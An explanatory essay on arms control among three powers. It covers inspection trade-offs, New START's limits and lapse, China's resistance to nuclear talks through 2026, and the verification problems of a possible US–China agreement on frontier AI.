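# Arms control with more than two powers, and China's part in agreements on AI safety

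## What arms control does, and where China stands

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit their weapons or military conduct. It can be a treaty with inspectors, a political pledge without them, or a standing promise to give warning of missile tests. Most of its rules and habits come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over two large and broadly similar nuclear arsenals. China now has the world's third-largest arsenal, and the fastest-growing one. It is also the only country whose artificial intelligence (AI) comes close to American AI. As in nuclear talks, anyone proposing a treaty to limit the most advanced AI systems must therefore consider whether Beijing would join, and on what terms.

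Rivals have reasons to limit their arms together even when they distrust each other. One reason is cost. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts military spending at about 2.2% of world output in 2016, and argues that states could reach the same settlements by bargaining as they do by arming, without the expense. Limits and warnings also reduce the risk of unintended war, because each side is less likely to mistake the other's exercise for an attack. Limits make planning easier too, since a military that knows the cap on its rival's missiles doesn't have to build for the worst it can imagine. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) says that binding, verified agreements arguably kept the US–Soviet nuclear race from getting worse.

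Governments usually have mixed motives for arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) sorts them into disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, and traces all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the two superpowers also used arms control jointly, to contain challenges to their dominance of the international system. That history gives a rising third power such as China some reason to be wary of arms control.

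The restraint takes several forms. Numerical limits cap how many weapons of a given type each side may hold. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships, and New START, the last treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 warheads until it expired in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. A ban sets the limit at zero, as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did for American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Rules of conduct restrict what a state does with its weapons without limiting how many it holds. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, forbids using chemical and biological weapons in war but not owning them. Notification is the least demanding form. In September 2024 China warned the United States, France and other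 countries, but not Japan or the Philippines, before it test-launched an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. The least intrusive tools are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. A state can use them without the observed state's permission. Next are declarations, in which each side reports its holdings and the others compare the report with what they can see. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors enter a facility. Managed access is a compromise form of on-site inspection that lets the host cover or close off unrelated secrets, as long as the inspectors can still confirm the point at issue.

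### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections are dangerous for the state being inspected. Fear of cheating does not by itself explain the rarity, because a state can ease that fear by letting inspectors in. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns the layout of the base.

Their model has two states. B may arm in secret; A watches, and can respond by attacking, by imposing sanctions or by arming in turn. In each period B can pay a cost *k* for a probability λ of obtaining the new weapon. If the attempt does not succeed at once, A detects it with probability τ. Under a deal, A makes concessions to B in return for restraint and withdraws them on discovering a violation. B has no reason to cheat as long as

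δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is B's temptation to try for the weapon. *G* is B's gain from having the weapon rather than being punished, multiplied by the chance of getting it, minus the cost of trying. On the left, *S* is the most A can offer for compliance, which comes out of what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The bracket accounts for B losing *S* if the weapon appears or if A detects the attempt. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts the future.

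Solving for τ gives τ_min, the least monitoring that will hold B to the deal. With the invented values δ = 0.99, *k* = 1, λ = 0.1, *S* = 5 and *G* = 50, A must be able to detect an attempt about 78% of the time. If the prize, *G*, is halved to 25, about 22% is enough. If A's satellites and spies can reach τ_min unaided, A and B can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which has no inspectors.

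If they cannot, B has to open up, and a ceiling comes into play. Beyond some level of openness, τ_max, A has learned so much about B's forces that it would do better to attack or to out-arm B than to keep the bargain. B foresees this and refuses. An inspected deal therefore exists only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max

Suppose that any inspection good enough to catch more than 60% of attempts would also give A a usable target list. In the example with the smaller prize, every detection rate between 22% and 60% supports an agreement. With the larger prize, A needs at least 78% but B can tolerate no more than 60%, so no inspection regime satisfies both. In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing of military use, no matter how great the temptation or how deep the hostility. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm. Both versions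 have only two states. With three, each must also consider what the other two might do with what they learn.

The historical evidence is fairly good. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore reassured no one, and war came in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and France would not accept comprehensive limits without them. Limits succeeded only for large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and hawks in legislatures have opposed treaties. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks have a case only because neither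 side will accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy them.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on how open the state is. Inspectors learn little new in a country with a free press and privately owned sites, but a great deal in one where the government controls the press and the army owns the factories. China is much closer to the second case. It has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and Kristensen and colleagues note that it has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. This secrecy is a reason to expect China to be reluctant to accept inspections even where it has no wish to cheat.

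### Technologies that serve armies and economies alike

The severity of the trade-off also depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why some military technology has proved controllable even though nearly all of it has civilian uses. They look at two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, given the object's physical features, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and if the technology is also highly integrated, a close look reveals more than the treaty covers.

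| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreement possible with no inspectors or with tight limits on them |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: close inspection needed, and tolerable | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: the "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail |

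The study covers twenty-four weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, and those changes are its most persuasive evidence. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted extensive inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads, so the Americans dropped their demand for inspectors and the first limits followed. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Once spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, a vehicle able to repair a satellite could also wreck one. The Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

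Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They argue that what makes a system military is in its code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. Because the same methods are spreading through both armies and businesses, that access would also expose much else. The argument is strong, but it is a forecast. AI is not one of the study's twenty-four technologies, and the study's rules exclude anything that merely enhances other weapons, as much military AI does. The difficulty of inspection may also depend on what a treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman observe that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on making bombs from it, because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. Data centres full of specialised chips share some of these features, which is why most schemes for checking AI training begin with the hardware. Vaynman and Volpe suggest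 regulating behaviour, whose effects other states can observe, instead of possession. Under that approach, nobody could respond until the harm had happened.

### The nuclear balance in 2026

The most widely used public estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. Its regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives Russia about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile at the start of 2026, the United States 3,700 and China 620. Russia and the United States also hold retired warheads that await dismantlement, which bring their total inventories to 5,420 and 5,042. The difference between stockpile and total inventory causes confusion. For example, Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* gives the two countries "more than 5,000 each", a figure that includes retired warheads neither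 military can use.

China maintains, as it did around the three-way summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, that Russia and the United States must first cut their arsenals substantially. Its smaller warhead stockpile gives this position some support. China had about 600 warheads a year earlier. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, but *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that even this would be only about a quarter of either rival's current stockpile. However, Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. A limit on warheads would therefore affect China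 very differently from a limit on launchers.

All these figures are uncertain because analysts build them from satellite images, parades, official statements and estimates of nuclear material. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's estimate of over 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to new silos. The Pentagon's past projections are also a reason for caution. In 1984 its intelligence agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s.

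### The United States and China in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States leads, and most estimates put China about half a year behind. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, finds that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates a lag of six to seven months, which would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine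 months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, had put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Although the two kinds of figure give very different impressions, they are compatible, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

Whether Washington needs an agreement with Beijing depends on what the US lead in AI is worth. Dario Amodei, the head of the US developer Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. ChinaTalk disagrees, arguing that if American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy, so the United States could regulate alone and probably keep its lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel sufficient, because nobody she asked in Washington could name a number. Chris McGuire, a former US National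 Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

Nuclear and AI agreements differ in who would have to sign them. Nuclear arms control is moving from two main powers to three, all of them governments that own their weapons. Two states lead frontier AI, but private companies build the models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Other countries also have developers, and the most advanced chips and the machines that make them come largely from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. A pact between Washington and Beijing would still have to bind the companies that build the models, and would depend on suppliers in countries that had not signed it. The nine cases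 below compare agreements that China has accepted with ones it has resisted or proposed, in older weapons and in AI, to help separate technological obstacles from political ones.

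## New START: a verified limit between two states

New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's missile bases for nine years. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, it took effect in February 2011, and both countries met its limits by the February 2018 deadline.

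### Three ceilings and a counting rule

The New START Treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A deployed missile is one that sits in its launcher, which may be a silo, a truck or a submarine tube. The limit of 800 included empty launchers, so neither side could keep a large reserve of them ready to fill.

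The parties counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas the 1991 START treaty had assigned each missile type a fixed number. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A missile with three warheads therefore used up three of the 1,550, one of the 700 and one of the 800. A bomber used up one of each, and an empty silo used up only one of the 800. The usual defence of the bomber rule is that neither air force keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its aircraft from day to day, so an inspector who counted them would normally find none.

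The bomber rule made the treaty's cuts look larger than they were. Sixty bombers with twenty weapons each would count as 60 warheads, though they could carry 1,200. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* objected on these grounds to the claim that the treaty reduced arsenals by a third. The previous agreement, the 2002 Moscow Treaty, had allowed between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. A country already at the bottom of that range had to remove only 150, less than nine percent, and might avoid even that reduction because of the bomber rule. The criticism is fair if the treaty's purpose was disarmament, but missiles mattered more if the purpose was to make each side's forces predictable, and the treaty counted the warheads actually deployed on them.

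New START did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons. It also allowed each country to modernise its nuclear forces and choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers.

### How each side checked the other

Verification began with an initial declaration of forces, which each side gave the other within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The declarations went into a shared database that listed the numbers, types, locations and technical features of all missiles, launchers and bombers under the treaty. Each side also put a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, on every missile and bomber, so that an inspector who found a missile could look it up.

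The two governments replaced the whole data set every six months and sent notifications in between. They had to report most changes within five days, and to give 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so the other side had time to observe it by satellite. They also had to give notice when a bomber spent more than 24 hours abroad. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) called the result a "living document" on the other side's forces.

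Each party could use satellites to check the other's paperwork. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means of verification, and not to hide treaty-limited weapons from them, though they could keep using ordinary shelters at missile bases. The parties also exhibited new weapons to each other. At a March 2011 exhibition, American officials had their first look at the RS-24, a new Russian mobile missile with several warheads.

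Each side could make 18 inspections a year to check the other's declarations. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, where the team could count warheads. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots and test ranges, or at sites where the host had destroyed or converted weapons.

At least 32 hours before American inspectors landed in Russia for a Type One visit to a missile base, Washington told Moscow that they were coming, but not which base they would visit. The team had at most ten members, all from a list that Russia had already had the chance to object to. Within four hours of arriving at an agreed airport, the team leader named the base. Within an hour of that, nothing big enough to hold a missile could leave the base, and crews could not open silo doors or work on warheads. If fewer than half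 of the base's deployed missiles were there, the Americans could pick another base or go home without using up one of their ten visits. Otherwise the Russians had 24 hours to get the inspectors to the base.

When the inspectors arrived, their escorts gave them a written statement of how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The team leader chose one missile for inspection only after receiving this statement. The Russians could put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a single warhead as it reenters the atmosphere, and the inspectors could examine the covers beforehand. The inspectors then looked at the front of the missile and counted the covered shapes, which should have matched the number in the statement. They could not take photographs, but they could ask the Russians to take one if something was unclear. The team then had up to 24 hours to check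 stored missiles and empty launchers, and wrote a report before leaving.

Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but the host had to declare every missile's load before it knew which one they would pick, so any false entry risked being discovered. Suppose a country had secretly put more warheads than it declared on one missile in ten. If all ten Type One visits in a year went to missile bases, and the inspectors chose at random, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of these missiles, and about 88% over two years. The covers let inspectors count the warheads but revealed almost nothing about their design. This simple form of managed access limited the military disadvantage of being inspected.

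The parties took disputes to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year. The longest-running dispute concerned launchers that the United States had converted so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. Russia complained that it could not verify that the conversions were permanent, and even wrote to the US Congress about it. *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that the treaty did not require the conversions to be permanent, and that the United States held that it had followed the agreed procedures. The commission had not resolved the dispute when FAS wrote, but both sides continued their inspections in the meantime.

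Both countries made full use of the system. FAS's *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications by 2020. The maximum for the two sides together was 36 inspections a year, or 324 over nine years. Inspections then stopped, but notifications continued, reaching 25,449 by February 2023.

### Why it worked between these two states

The two arsenals were already close in size, so both countries could accept equal ceilings. In March 2012, according to the US State Department, the United States had 1,737 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,492, with totals of 1,040 and 881 launchers and bombers. Neither country had to accept permanent inferiority or build up to reach the cap. Russian commentators still treat parity as the purpose of such treaties. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova,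 2026), the military analyst Igor Korotchenko defends parity as essential and says that Russia is ready for another two-party treaty with inspections. The article comes from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, so it is better evidence of Moscow's public messaging than of what Moscow would sign.

The United States and Russia had also already agreed on most of the definitions they needed. It takes long negotiation to settle when a missile is "deployed" or when a new silo begins to count (when its door is first installed and closed). The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that New START follows many of the conventions of the 1991 treaty, and the US State Department (2010) said that the new verification system drew on 15 years of practice under the old one. Both sides had experienced inspectors, while China has no comparable history with either country.

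Finally, each side could punish cheating on its own. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The threat to leave was serious because both countries had spare warheads in storage and missiles with room for more. FAS judged in 2020 that Russia could add warheads to its missiles, but that the United States could do the same on more launchers and so was at no strategic disadvantage. Because the other side could soon match a cheat's gains, the benefit of cheating (*G* in Coe and Vaynman's model) was small, and the treaty needed little monitoring.

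The same calculation is harder when a third armed power is outside the treaty. A country deciding how to answer a violation, or whether to stay within the limits, also has to consider what that power is building.

### From suspended inspections to expiry

On-site inspections were the first part of the system to stop. The two governments agreed to halt them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that August formally blocked inspections of its bases. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty for refusing inspections and failing to reschedule a meeting of the commission.

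On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, his conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, called the decision irresponsible and offered to discuss strategic arms "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". A later American offer of talks without preconditions also failed, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

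Russia stopped inspections, data exchanges, most notifications and the commission's meetings, but its foreign ministry said it would keep to the central limits, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The United States retaliated by ending its side of the twice-yearly data exchange in March 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, and in June it stopped sending most notifications and facilitating Russian inspections. The US State Department (2023) referred to Russia's "purported suspension" of the treaty. The treaty provides for withdrawal but has no clause on suspension.

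From 2023 the limit could no longer be checked by the agreed means. The United States still published its own totals. *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* gives 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and exactly 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers for March 2023. The Washington Times (2023) listed 1,458 warheads for Russia, but added that, according to an earlier State Department report, Russia might have deployed more than 1,550. Inspectors could once have helped to settle this doubt. American satellite images could still show how many silos there were, but not how many warheads were on the missiles inside.

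The United States and Russia extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, the most its text allowed. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for one year after expiry if the United States did the same. It would have been a political pledge, with no inspectors and no data exchange. The United States did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the two discussed a successor. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way, and its source said that Moscow saw no sense in making further proposals.

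When the treaty ended, so did all three ceilings, the inspections, the database, the commission, and the promises not to interfere with satellites or hide weapons from them. Some older arrangements outlasted it. In 2023 the State Department said that it was still notifying Russia of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement. In November 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) reported in *From declaration to feasibility* that both countries were still carrying out a range of Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk. These measures demand much less of the two countries than New START did. A launch notice reveals little that the other side's early-warning satellites would not soon detect, and it doesn't require either country to give up a weapon.

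### Did the demand for China cost the limits?

The American case for letting the treaty lapse rests on China. ECFR reports that officials of the second Trump administration cite China's build-up in calling for multilateral talks on a successor. The negotiators set the 1,550-warhead ceiling in 2010 with one large rival in mind. If China's arsenal grows as the Pentagon expects, the United States would face two large nuclear powers with a force sized to match one. A treaty that bound only Washington and Moscow would not slow China's build-up.

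Kommersant's headline makes the counter-argument that the American "better" became the enemy of the good. In this view, Washington wanted a better agreement that included China and ended up with no limits on anyone. Russia's government and its allies make the same argument. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) quotes a declaration by the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance, regretting that nothing came of Moscow's "constructive initiative". In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva blames American readiness to use what the translation calls a "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently the reserve of warheads that the United States could load back onto its missiles.

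Moscow's account leaves out that Russia had itself dismantled the verification three years earlier, and that it had its own condition about third parties, France and Britain. Both refuse to join, pointing like China to their much smaller arsenals (about 290 and 225 warheads respectively, according to Kommersant's *Три в уме*). On the one-year offer, though, critics of the American refusal have the better argument. Russia and the United States hold about 86 percent of the world's warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), while China's stockpile grew by only about 20 in the year before the treaty expired. The American worry concerns the forces of 2030 and later, and a pledge that ran out in February 2027 would not have prevented talks with China before then. Defenders of the refusal could reply that one-year pledges tend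 to be renewed, and that the United States would have been trusting Russia's word on warhead numbers. Those are reasons to put a modest value on the offer, but weaker reasons to turn it down, since the United States now has no promise from Russia about those numbers at all.

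## The effort to bring China into nuclear limits, 2019 to 2026

When New START expired, the United States had been asking China to accept nuclear limits for almost seven years. In 2019 John Bolton, then Donald Trump's national security adviser, argued that two-party talks made no sense in a world with several nuclear powers, because China stayed outside them and "can build up to an unlimited level". The White House wanted one agreement that would bind Russia and China and cover the shorter-range Russian weapons that New START left out. In May of that year, Trump said he had already spoken to the Chinese, who "very much would like to be a part of that deal". China's foreign ministry denied it, according to the Arms Control Association's *China’s Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*.

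### Empty seats in Vienna

American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna on 22 June 2020 to discuss the future of New START, which was due to expire the following February. Tandon, Panina and Ehret (2020), in *Opening Nuclear Talks With Russia, U.S. May Also Be Ending Them*, reported that the Trump administration had insisted, without success, that China attend. The Americans drew attention to the empty seats meant for a Chinese delegation. Responsible Statecraft (2020) quoted the Chinese spokesman Zhao Lijian as saying that China had "no intention to take part in a trilateral arms control negotiation".

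Two weeks later Fu Cong, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the Americans were "ready to come down to the Chinese level". Associated Press (2020) reported that he immediately added that he knew this would not happen. According to CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020), China then had about 320 warheads and the United States at least 5,000, more than 4,500 of which it would have had to eliminate. Reif and Bugos, in *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*, called the offer a non-starter for the Trump administration.

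China Daily (2020) also quoted Fu calling the three-way proposal a ploy that would give Washington a pretext to abandon New START. He was partly right, since the second Trump administration later cited China's absence when it let the treaty lapse.

Marshall Billingslea, who led the American team in Vienna, said the United States could not accept a China that "builds up and achieves some form of rough nuclear parity", according to a briefing quoted by the American magazine Coffee or Die. Washington was also unwilling to reduce its own arsenal to China's level. Any agreement would therefore have kept China in third place, and Beijing had no evident reason to sign one.

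Not every Chinese expert supported the refusal. In Arbatov and Zhao's *Trilateral Arms Control?* (2020), Tong Zhao made a case for China's participation.

### Consultations and a white paper

The Biden administration asked for less. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials met for what Beijing called "consultations" on arms control and non-proliferation. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce the risk of war, but the two sides reportedly made little progress. ECFR notes that China suspended the talks in 2024, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had not required China to give up any weapons, so it lost little by suspending them. By contrast, American and Russian inspectors kept visiting the other country's bases after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, because each side was getting information it wanted.

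Trump took up the subject again after he returned to office. In October 2025 he said China was a "distant third" in nuclear weapons but "will be even in 5 years", according to Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi*. To match the United States by then, China would have to add about 600 warheads a year, far more than the Pentagon expects. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in TASS's *Russia not going to push China into arms control talks with US* that Moscow would not press Beijing to join arms control talks, and that the new US administration had made no formal proposal for three-way talks.

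On 27 November 2025 the Chinese government set out its position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It promised to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum required for national security and never to enter an arms race. It argued that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts, and that all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Fu had named a level in 2020, but the white paper gives no number, so Washington and Moscow can't tell how far they would have to cut before China joined the negotiations.

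Beijing holds that each country should decide for itself what to reveal, and that "transparency in intentions and policies" matters most. Robert Rust of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, wrote that fuller disclosure was never likely (*How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, 2025). China did confirm that it is improving its early warning and rapid response. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that this does not confirm a US intelligence claim that China is preparing to launch its silo-based missiles on warning of an attack.

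The document also lists grievances against "a certain country", including American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties, the planned Golden Dome missile defence system, and the stationing of intermediate-range missiles in Asia. These are the most likely subjects of any bargain. *What comes after New START?*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, warns that if Trump wants to bring China in, he will have to discuss matters uncomfortable for Washington.

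### The 2026 review conference

China and the United States argued the point in public in spring 2026, at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this 1970 treaty, most of the 191 parties renounce nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise in Article VI to pursue disarmament. These five are known as the P5 because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

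Christopher Yeaw, for the United States, criticised China's build-up, alleged that China had carried out a secret nuclear test, and said that Washington had proposed multilateral talks because Article VI applied to all five nuclear-weapon states. China's Sun Xiaobo replied that the country with the largest arsenal was using the proposal to shift its responsibilities onto others, and that China had "no interest" in it. (Russia's stockpile is in fact larger than America's.) *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports both speeches.

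The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the P5's resistance to serious talks on disarmament, and the drafting history supports this. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five had worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft had dropped or weakened the references to no first use, a successor to New START and the expansion of arsenals. China lost its favourite proposal but avoided criticism of its build-up, while Washington and Moscow avoided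 a call to negotiate. The language that remained was mostly about dialogue, transparency and risk reduction.

### What the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for about 70 minutes, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration has four points, and nuclear weapons come last, after UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the two sentences on nuclear weapons, the leaders affirmed once again that nobody can win a nuclear war and that it "must never be fought". They also said that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has the full text.

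The word "will" makes this a commitment, but only to talk. Governments can discuss nuclear risks without saying how many weapons they have, and talks on proliferation would be about other countries' weapons. The leaders set no date, place or level for the dialogue, and they did not mention limits or reductions. Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* notes that they did not commit to a new treaty.

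The P5 had gone further in January 2022. Their leaders used the same sentence about nuclear war, and according to Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, they also reaffirmed their duty to negotiate under Article VI and said that they did not target their weapons at one another or at any other state. They promised to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised launch, seek ways of avoiding an arms race, and pursue constructive dialogue. The Shenzhen text includes only the sentence about nuclear war and a reference to dialogue. The longer statement made little practical difference. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and China's stockpile continued to grow.

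In Shenzhen, China agreed for the first time to a dedicated nuclear dialogue with the United States and Russia. It had previously discussed nuclear risks with Washington alone and among the P5. Lebanon24 (2026), summarising an analysis by Responsible Statecraft, treats the new format as the pledge's main significance. The shift is small, because China still hasn't agreed to join three-way disarmament negotiations, which its spokesman Guo Jiakun had called "unreasonable and unrealistic". Xi also called in Shenzhen for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, a goal a government can support indefinitely while rejecting every partial limit. Jiang Zemin had used the same formula in 1999 (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026).

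Little has followed so far. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov told Interfax (2026) that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or among the three. He called the declaration a possible starting point, but added that nuclear risks could not be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. An agenda that broad would give Moscow many ways to slow the talks. In late November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work but had not scheduled separate three-way consultations, according to Bashinform (2026), a Russian regional news agency.

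Trump told Reuters on the flight home that limiting nuclear weapons is "a very hard thing for me as a president to do". He said that Xi agreed with the concept, but that it was hard for anyone to say "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half". He promised to keep raising the subject (*Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, The Straits Times).

### The arguments for and against China's refusal

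China's main argument is that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. This is a good argument against cutting China's arsenal now, but a weaker one against a ceiling somewhat above the present level, which would require no cuts. The argument also weakens as China adds warheads.

Beijing's claim that the two largest powers bear a special responsibility has some historical basis, since they built most of the world's nuclear weapons. Americans can answer that they and the Russians have already done a great deal. CISAC notes that New START brought their strategic forces down to levels not seen since the 1960s, and China expanded its own arsenal while the treaty was in force. China replies that the United States has since left several of the agreements that made restraint possible.

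China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and wants the other four members of the P5 to do the same. It sent them a draft treaty in 1994 and raised the idea again in 2024. ECFR reports that critics consider such a pledge unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. Inspectors cannot verify intentions, and Washington would have to give up the option of first use, which some of its allies rely on for protection. But how a country keeps its forces is some evidence of its intentions. China's pledge is more believable because it stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. Greater readiness to launch makes the pledge less believable, though firing a missile on warning of an attack would arguably still be second use.

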